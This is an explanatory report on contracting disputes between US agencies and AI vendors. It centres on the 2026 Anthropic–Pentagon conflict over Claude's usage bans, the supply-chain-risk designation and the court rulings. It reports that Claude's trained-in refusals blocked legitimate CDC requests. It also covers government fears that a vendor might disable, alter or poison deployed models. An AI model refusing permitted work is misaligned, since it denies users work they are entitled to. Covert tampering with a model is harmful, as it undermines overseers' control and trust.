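# Resolving disputes between government agencies and AI vendors

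## What governments agree to when they buy AI

Government agencies buy most of their advanced AI from private companies, and sometimes disagree with them about what an agency may do with a model, what precautions the agency must take, or what happens when the company replaces the model. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write software and, when connected to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. The vendor is the company that develops the model, even if another firm sells it to the agency.

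The terms of sale are especially important in this market because governments do not lead the development of the technology they are buying. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on how the US military buys AI, points out that private firms drive the field and invest in it mainly for business and consumer customers. China and Russia can order such firms to work for the state, but the US government has to attract them, except when it makes rare use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to put federal orders first.

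American purchases are also the best documented, largely because of a 2026 lawsuit between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the "Department of War" in the court papers). The two had fallen out over limits on how the military could use Claude, and the case made many ordinary contracting details public.

### The chain from vendor to user

An agency seldom deals with a single company. In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for the US government, published a draft contract clause for AI that divided the supply chain into four roles. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a developer trains the model, a system operator hosts it on cloud computers, an integrator adapts it to a particular job, and a service provider delivers the finished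 application to government users. One firm can fill several of these roles. GSA later dropped the four definitions and tied subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data, but the roles are still a useful way to describe the supply chain.

The prime contractor, the firm that holds the contract with the agency, is often not the AI vendor. The law firm Baker Botts, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool sends its work to another company's model under a standard online agreement that the small company had to accept unchanged. The model's vendor and the Department have no contract with each other. An earlier GSA draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), called a company in the vendor's position a "Service Provider", which supplies the AI system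 "but is not a party to the contract". That draft made the prime contractor responsible for the Service Provider's conduct, a heavy duty for a small firm with no bargaining power over its supplier.

Claude reached the Pentagon through such a chain. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had used versions of Claude built for national security work since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and defense contractors built Claude into their own products. It was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, its list of prohibited uses. But Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, signed in July 2025 for two years and worth up to $200 million. A vendor can therefore supply an agency both directly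 and through partners, so the parties to a dispute first have to work out which document covers the use in question.

Procurement law encourages these chains. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US government buying, directs agencies to buy commercial products where suitable ones exist. The rewritten *Part 12—Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2025) also directs agencies to make prime contractors and subcontractors "at all tiers" build commercial products into what they supply, as far as practicable. Security vetting probably encourages these chains too. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support classified projects, and a newcomer can save time by working through a firm that already has its clearances.

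The contracting officer is the government official with legal authority to sign, change and end the contract. Bowne noted that under the FAR, talks with a contractor during a competition or a modification go through this officer. The officer also gives the first ruling on a contractor's formal claim. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's article on how the Pentagon acquires rights in AI systems, quotes the statute that makes this ruling final unless the contractor appeals in time. The people who use the model every day and the senior officials who argue about it in public usually have none of these powers. A vendor further down the contracting chain has no contract with the officer and must normally raise its complaint with the prime contractor.

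### Three ways to buy

Most federal purchases are ordinary procurement contracts under the FAR. The agency starts from a requirement, and the regulations prescribe many of the terms, including some that commercial customers rarely get. One is termination for convenience, which lets the government end a contract without alleging fault if it pays set costs. For commercial software, though, FAR section *12.212 Computer software* (2026) has agencies buy under the "licenses customarily provided to the public", and the government gets only the rights in that license. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has a matching rule in *227.7202-1 Policy* (2026). If a vendor's customary license includes its usage policy, the agency accepts that policy when it buys the software.

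Both rules make the same exceptions, for licenses that conflict with federal law or don't meet the government's needs. An agency that finds a vendor's restrictions incompatible with its work can ask for different terms, such as an any-lawful-use clause, which lets it use the model for any legal purpose. The vendor can then agree or decline the contract. The FAR is being rewritten, so its section numbers are changing. Under a DoD memorandum, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12*, Pentagon contracting officers have used the new Part 12 since February 1, 2026. The new part covers software in section 12.107.

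Agencies can also order from a central catalogue. GSA negotiates with a seller once, and agencies across the government then place orders on the agreed terms. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported one such arrangement in October 2026, a 40% discount on usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase. Catalogue sales are commercial sales, so the customary license would normally be the starting point here too. But GSA's final AI clause, effective October 19, 2026, overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers may choose whether to add the clause to existing contracts. An agency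 whose contract lacks the clause could therefore be bound by parts of a vendor's policy that do not bind another agency using the same model at the same time.

The remaining form is the "other transaction" agreement, a contract that falls outside the FAR and that Congress intended for research, prototypes and experiments. The parties negotiate nearly everything. In Bowne's detailed comparison of the two systems, an other transaction starts from a problem for the company to solve, allows frequent changes along the way, and often ends with terms on intellectual property and disputes that resemble those of a private deal. Some federal rules still apply, such as those on procurement integrity and on how Congress lets agencies spend money. The agreement doesn't automatically include a vendor's usage policy or rank it below other terms, so the policy's force depends on what the parties write down.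 Bowne came to favor this form after surveying and interviewing AI executives, because firms liked flexible, quick contracts. That flexibility can cause problems in a dispute, because the parties may have left out a disputes procedure that a FAR contract would have supplied.

### Where a vendor's limits sit

A vendor can restrict its model in other ways besides the contract. The District Court described three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude, and the same division applies to other vendors' models.

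The deepest layer is training. While building the model, the vendor shapes how it responds, so that it tends to refuse some requests and handle others with care. This layer works wherever the model runs, and the vendor doesn't need to monitor anyone or ask anyone's permission. But training only produces tendencies, so the model will sometimes refuse a legitimate request or comply with one that its developers meant to rule out. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, ran into refusals because it was using the general commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court found no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even careless.

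A vendor can surround a model with filters and monitors that run while people use it. In the commercial version of Claude, these safeguards detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes stop it. Whoever runs the computers controls the safeguards. On the Pentagon's version, a limited monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores.

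The usage policy, the outermost layer, is only a set of written terms. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's platform partners was looser than its commercial one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. To act on a breach, the vendor would have to learn of it from somebody else and rely on its contract, which might be with another company rather than the government.

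How much a vendor can enforce alone therefore depends heavily on where the model runs. When the vendor hosts the model, requests are processed on its own computers, so it can filter them, look for patterns of misuse, suspend an account and put a new version into service overnight. The vendor can then use all three layers. When the vendor instead hands over a fixed copy for use on government systems, only the training still works without the customer's cooperation, and the vendor can no longer change that training. Copies that a cloud company runs for the agency fall between these two cases, and the cloud company may be the one able to shut them off.

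People who argue about vendor control often have different arrangements in mind. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. That worry is reasonable when a model runs on the vendor's servers. But Anthropic gave the District Court evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the copies the Pentagon used once they were delivered, and the government did not rebut it. A fixed copy protects the agency from sudden interference, but it goes out of date, and the agency still needs the vendor to supply the next one.

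### Why AI purchases lead to disputes

An agency that buys trucks or payroll software knows roughly what it will do with them, but the same general-purpose model can summarize a hospital's records and search intercepted messages. Neither side can list all the uses when they sign, and the vendor may never have considered some that emerge later. This leads to disputes over permitted use, which are about whether the agency may use the model for a given purpose at all. For example, a tax agency might start using a model to search citizens' social media posts for signs of hidden income, and the vendor might object that its policy forbids covert monitoring of individuals.

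Models also behave unpredictably. The District Court noted that they can produce responses that depart from their developers' goals or reflect mistakes in the training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. The government conceded in the Anthropic case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, which helps, but no set of test prompts covers everything users will ask. Vendors and agencies therefore look for other precautions. In a dispute over a safety condition, both sides accept the use but disagree about the safeguards it requires. For example, a veterans' hospital might stop having nurses check the model's advice on which patients to see first because the checks slow the queue, and the vendor might reply that the license requires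 them.

A dispute over a model change arises when the vendor alters, replaces or withdraws a model and the agency objects to the change, its timing or its effects. For example, a customs service might spend a year testing a model that translates shipping documents, only for the vendor to retire it and offer a successor that refuses to translate papers about chemicals. Claude models are not updated the way conventional software is. According to the court, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the government then has to test the new model from the start. Military buyers have long worried about depending on a manufacturer for upkeep. Trope cited a 2006 report by Congress's audit office, which found that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights they needed to sustain some equipment, including the C-17 and F-22 aircraft. With those rights, an air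 force can repair a plane or hire another firm to do it.

Some disputes fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude in lethal autonomous warfare looked like a dispute over permitted use, and the Pentagon treated it as a private company's attempt to veto military decisions. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a safety reason, saying the company did not think the model was reliable enough for the task. The category affects who has the better claim to decide. Elected governments have a strong case for choosing which lawful missions to pursue, but the developer may know more about when its model fails.

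## How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon used Claude for well over a year before it asked Anthropic to lift all limits on what the military could do with it. US defense and intelligence agencies started using the model in 2024. The Pentagon used it that year in connection with military operations, according to an order from the federal appeals court in Washington, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for national security customers but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of autonomous warfare in which a model picks out a military target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches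 the strike itself.

The government trusted Claude with more sensitive work despite the bans, which were in force when the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon authorized Claude for the most demanding class of unclassified cloud work. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, followed in July, and in August Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer the government version of Claude to all three branches. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before March 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court, adds that the company had never supplied a model to any customer without a usage policy and that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon had not objected to this one.

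### The demand for all lawful uses

The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed expanding the use of Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which would also cover the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but not the two bans.

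The District Court described no agreed procedure for renegotiating usage terms already in force. Anthropic could therefore start from the existing policy, while the Pentagon could insist on its new clause as a condition of any further business.

Amodei, negotiating for Anthropic, and Michael, negotiating for the Pentagon, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. The talks soon stalled for several weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill in December. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that Michael wrote on January 14 to restart them. The next day Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the limits Anthropic wanted. He wrote that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.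 In one of his emails, Michael mentioned the threat environment and asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of "all lawful use cases". The court found the private exchanges respectful throughout.

The two sides were less careful in public. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts include any-lawful-use language, which probably left Michael little room to compromise. Hegseth also said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei published a long essay in January that called for a hard line against abuses of AI by democratic governments, and he discussed the same subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. People familiar with the talks described them to reporters. Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise", and Amodei objected to public remarks by senior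 officials.

The parties seem not to have agreed on what either could say in public while they negotiated. Michael later wrote that Anthropic had used the Pentagon's good-faith negotiations for its own public relations, and he cited this as a reason to distrust the company. But Hegseth had also been making the Pentagon's case in public.

### What each side argued

Anthropic gave a different reason for each ban. On lethal autonomous warfare, it argued from its training and testing of Claude that the model could not yet do this work reliably, and that an error could kill American service members or civilians. A use can be legal and still exceed what a product can safely do. Anthropic saw its ban much as an aircraft manufacturer sees a published maximum load, as a safety limit on its product rather than an attempt to command the military.

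Anthropic argued that the law on mass surveillance had fallen behind the technology. Amodei wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" when a government watches its own citizens, and that lawmakers did not have such abilities in mind when they wrote today's rules. Much of the protection people have today is practical, because no agency has enough staff to read and connect everything it may lawfully collect. A model could do that work, and if the law has gaps, a promise to use the model lawfully would not rule out the surveillance they allow. The company also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

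Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. Anthropic did not claim a right to keep the Pentagon's business on these terms.

The Pentagon objected to a private company setting limits on the military's use of AI. According to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities as Anthropic sues Trump*, officials said that the two uses Anthropic prohibited were already not permitted, because humans stay involved in lethal decisions and the military does not conduct domestic surveillance. The armed forces answer to an elected president and work under laws that Congress passes and courts interpret, while a vendor's executives do not answer to any of them for their views on a military operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology,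 that operational control belonged to the military and the president, "not a tech company".

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) made the practical argument that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology that missions depend on. A commander's lawyers can interpret a statute, but only the vendor can say for certain what it means by "mass surveillance". For example, an analyst lawfully tracking a foreign spy network might need to search a large set of messages, many of them from Americans, and might not know whether the ban applied.

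The D.C. Circuit gave this argument more weight because Anthropic builds some of its values into the model as well as writing them into contracts. The judges noted that these built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found. On this view, the Pentagon could not rule out that a disagreement over contract wording would affect how Anthropic trained the next model.

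If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, the bans would have restricted it little at first. The two sides were arguing mainly about borderline cases and what the military might want to do later with better models. Anthropic had the stronger claim to be heard on reliability, because it knew the model best and tests could have shown whether it was right. But the two sides had no agreed way to run such tests together or submit the results to a neutral expert. Anthropic's surveillance argument was harder to press on a customer, because Congress and the courts normally decide whether the law protects Americans well enough. A company is still free to refuse to sell a product for a purpose it thinks dangerous.

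### The phone call and the questioned operation

Two episodes made the Pentagon's worry about a veto more concrete. One arose from a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. In a court declaration in March 2026, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's bans. In his memorandum recommending action against Anthropic, he had described this more broadly, as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

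Anthropic denied ever asking for such a role. The District Court said Michael's evidence referred to an offer by Anthropic to permit exceptions, and found no sign that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

Both sides may have been describing the same conversation fairly. An offer to consider exceptions is a concession from a vendor with a flat ban, but to an officer it can sound like an instruction to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle. A ship's crew under missile attack could hardly wait for someone in San Francisco to answer a call. Anthropic had no technical means of blocking the model on the Pentagon's systems, so only the contract would have required the call, but a military that means to keep its contracts would still have had to make it. The court described no agreed procedure for who could grant an exception, how quickly, or whether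 the military could go ahead if nobody answered.

In the other episode, according to Michael, an Anthropic executive he did not name questioned the use of Claude in a live military operation while talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identified the likely occasion from media reports that Anthropic had put into the court record. On January 3, US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. According to those reports, Anthropic later expressed concern to Palantir, a defense software firm, about how the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working.

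Anthropic suggested that the dispute was a misunderstanding. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question, and the government did not dispute in court that he had said so. He also said publicly that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

The courts differed on how much the episode mattered. The District Court noted that nobody had established what the executive was asking about. The question might have been about the operation's morality or legality, or about whether Claude could do the job. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an ongoing operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Michael's memorandum doesn't quite fit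 that description, because he wrote that the terms in the prime contractor's agreement "clearly permitted" the use. He seems to have feared that Anthropic might change its mind about what its terms allowed.

A vendor has legitimate reasons to ask how customers use its model, especially when it cannot observe that use. But Anthropic and the Pentagon had no agreed channel for such questions. The executive made the remark to another company, so it presumably reached the Pentagon secondhand, without a written question for officials to answer or a record of what Anthropic wanted to know.

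### From the deadline to the designation

On February 24, 2026, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. According to Heck's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

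He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national security grounds. Hegseth said this would cut the company off from the Pentagon and anyone affiliated with it, as well as from every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

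In one meeting, the dispute went from a negotiation over wording to a threat against most of the company's government business, and the company had three days to respond. The parties had not agreed on any intermediate step, such as a review by officials who had not taken part in the talks. They also had no rule for what each side had to do while the question was undecided. For instance, the existing policy could have stayed in force for current work while the GenAI.mil plan waited, but nothing required either side to accept that.

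Anthropic refused on February 26. Amodei accepted in a public statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said the company could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

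Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted an order of his own on X. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and told every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military to immediately stop "any commercial activity" with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and called his decision final.

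Hours after the Pentagon announced the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI said it would supply the Pentagon with AI. Amodei told staff in a memo that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater" and that some of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about it was "straight up lies". The memo leaked to the press within days. Government lawyers later cited it as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although nothing suggests that Hegseth had seen it when he made the designation.

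The formal paperwork came after the public announcement. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael argued that an ordinary business negotiation had grown into an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited the usage terms, the supposed approval role, the publicity and the questioned operation. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4 under two statutes, Section 3252 and Section 4713. The District Court later set aside the designation under Section 3252, and the appeals court upheld the one under Section 4713. According to Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October 2026, and the appeal was still pending in November.

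Michael and Amodei kept exchanging drafts during this time. On the morning of March 4, before the notice arrived, Michael thanked Amodei for his quick reply and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have attached updated contract language, and said he hoped it would work because he was running out of time. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memorandum.

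The government argued that the continuing talks showed it was not punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The District Court drew the opposite conclusion, thinking that officials might have quietly made a deal with the company once they had made an example of it. A kinder reading of the Pentagon's conduct is that the danger lay in the contract terms and better terms would have removed it, but this does not fit well with the government's lawyers later telling the court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever rights the Pentagon had under the contract. In any case, the parties had never agreed that punitive steps would wait until talks had ended, so an official could be close to a deal with a company that his own department had already designated.

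### What the order meant for other agencies and contractors

Civilian agencies that had taken no part in the dispute began to remove Claude on the evening of the President's post and over the following days. GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service for agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the government, blocked access at once. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company wherever it was a subcontractor. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model.

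More agencies followed in the first week of March. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the week, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to block the company's tools with its firewalls. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used the company's models. Some agencies took less final steps, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which suspended access until it received further guidance. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that a few of the agencies it sued, including the Social Security Administration, had taken any action.

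These agencies stood to lose tools that their staff had built into daily work, and they had little time to find out how much of that work depended on them. On March 2 the Department of Health and Human Services, which was disabling its version of Claude, told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency would normally do before deciding to remove a tool. Agencies with no complaint about the model shut it off within days, even though the Pentagon, which said that Claude might endanger its troops, could keep using it for up to six months. Those agencies had no agreed interim rule for keeping the service running while someone examined whether the Pentagon's concerns applied to their work.

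On March 26 the District Court temporarily blocked the directives, including the civilian ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose other vendors by lawful means. On April 8 the appeals court declined to suspend the separate designation under Section 4713 while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that, after these two decisions, contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with Anthropic while the litigation continued. By September officials were describing the company differently. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and that Michael had then said the company was still a designated supply chain risk.

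The first weeks were especially confusing for contractors because Hegseth's post covered all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed so broad an order, but companies had to decide what to do before then. Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their ties with Anthropic. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, moved a Food and Drug Administration project from Claude to a competing model. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and would cost it at least half its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue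 had grown that spring, but by then the court had blocked the measures.

A contractor might have to do more than cancel a subscription to comply. Trade associations told the court that their members had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon work. Some products contained code or other material that Claude had helped produce, and the associations said their members had received no clear guidance on whether the ban applied to it.

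## Blacklisting powers and what the courts said about them

The two statutes that the Pentagon used against Anthropic are narrower than Hegseth's post, but both let an agency keep a vendor out of contracts that other firms hold. A vendor that refuses a clause may therefore lose much more than the contract it is negotiating.

### Section 3252

Congress put what is now Section 3252 into the defense authorization act for 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, legislators worried that the globalization of the technology industry had left military networks open to attack, for example through counterfeit parts or malicious code from a supplier. They let the Secretary of Defense exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", which they defined as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise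 subvert the system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

The power covers only national security systems, such as those the military uses for intelligence, for commanding its forces or inside weapons. It can extend to a subcontractor whose technology goes into one of these systems, but not to equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. If a defense firm builds Claude into targeting software, the Secretary could order its removal. Section 3252 gives him no say over whether the firm's accountants use Claude to draft invoices, or over what the Department of Agriculture buys.

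Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". He must also notify committees of Congress and tell them which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The statute does not entitle the supplier to a warning or a hearing. The District Court presumed that Congress left these out because most hostile suppliers would be foreign and have no constitutional right to them. A wrongly suspected supplier therefore depends heavily on officials taking the internal steps seriously.

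### Section 4713

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the heads of other agencies can use it too. The D.C. Circuit explained that it addresses the risk that "any person" may sabotage a covered technology product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to spy on it, disrupt it or manipulate how it works. "Any person" clearly includes an American company with a published usage policy, which would be harder to classify as an adversary. "Manipulate" is also a looser word than "subvert". A vendor arguably manipulates a model's function when it openly trains the model to refuse certain tasks, although the word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious acts.

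The agency head must make a written finding of necessity, applying the same test of less intrusive measures, and must specify what kinds of action the agency may take. The agency can then refuse to contract with the supplier and can bar its contractors from using the supplier for the agency's work. That would stop a prime contractor from running the Pentagon's logistics software on Claude, but not from using Claude in its work for a bank.

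Under Section 4713, the supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond before the agency head decides. If "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action, the agency head may delay the notice but must give it as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency. A supplier has 60 days to challenge the exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that may hear the case.

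| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretary of Defense | The head of an agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Milder measures | Must not be reasonably available | Must not be reasonably available |
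| Notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
| Reach over subcontractors | Those supplying national security systems | Those doing work for the agency |

### Debarment and the Defense Production Act

Debarment, an older way for the government to exclude a company, disqualifies a firm from new federal contracts, usually for misconduct such as fraud. The regulations give the firm notice and a chance to answer. Other contractors also may not normally give a debarred firm a subcontract worth more than $45,000. The District Court cited this rule to show that the Pentagon had ordinary means of dealing with a risky subcontractor.

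That point is weaker than it looks for AI, because the rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, and a standard model sold to everyone might qualify for the exemption. Debarment is also poorly suited to bargaining disputes, because a company that declines a contract term has not defrauded anyone, and the government would have trouble presenting the refusal as misconduct.

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth had threatened to use instead, would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The District Court thought this inconsistent with calling the same company a threat a few days later. A military can need a product badly and still distrust its maker, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But an official who feared that Anthropic would poison its models would have had little reason to force it to supply more of them.

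The government did not carry out this threat, so neither court had to decide whether the government can use the act to make a vendor drop its usage policy. An order to drop the policy would not have changed Claude's training. Anthropic would have had to build a different model to remove a refusal that came from training.

### How the dispute reached two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, 2026, because only the D.C. Circuit can hear Section 4713 cases. It challenged the Section 4713 designation in that court and everything else in the District Court in California, including the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's post and the President's order to civilian agencies.

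The courts disagreed from the start. When the District Court blocked the measures in March, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict. The judges did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they sped up the case so that they could. They treated Anthropic's injury as mainly financial, while the District Court later treated it as a loss of constitutional rights.

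The three appeals judges heard the case on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's finding. On June 3 the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and kept it. Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026) reported that Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision as a precaution and that the court joined it to the first.

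### The California ruling of August 27

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She relied heavily on how the government's account of the danger had changed. In March, Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updated models. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and arguing instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude.

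The government had also kept working with the company. In April, White House officials discussed a new Anthropic model, Mythos, with Amodei, and according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it. The District Court noted that the government gave no evidence explaining why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage speech, but argued that contract negotiations are not protected. Lin disagreed because the limits on military AI are a matter of great public concern even when they come up in a negotiation. As evidence of motive, she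 cited the posts by Trump and Hegseth, in which they attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's conduct in the press among the things that had raised the risk.

The government answered that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had quietly refused the any-lawful-use clause. This was its best argument, because a retaliation claim fails if the official would have done the same thing anyway. Lin rejected it for two reasons. The Pentagon had worked with the restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. Its lawyers also now said they feared secret tampering whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon, which suggested that Anthropic could not have avoided the blacklisting by signing.

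The timing is less conclusive than she made it out to be. Anthropic's final refusal and Amodei's public statement both came on February 26, so the measures taken a day later could have been a response to either. The memorandum is stronger evidence because Michael gave the publicity as a reason in it. But he also gave the usage terms as a reason, and nobody can observe what Hegseth would have done if the terms had been the only issue.

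Courts usually give the government more leeway when it acts as an employer or a customer. They weigh its interest in running its operations against the speaker's rights, a test called *Pickering* balancing. Lin held that the test did not apply, because barring a company from every agency and from private deals with defense contractors goes well beyond managing a contract. She also said the government would have failed the test anyway, since measures that broad had little to do with the risk of a poisoned model.

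Lin found that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. The Constitution normally requires a warning and a chance to reply before the government does both. Lin relied on *Hesai*, a ruling from earlier in August in which the D.C. Circuit required such a warning for a firm the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. An emergency can justify acting first, but she saw none. The Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have given Anthropic a hearing before accepting another. At that hearing, Anthropic could quickly have corrected the belief that it had a back door into the Pentagon's systems.

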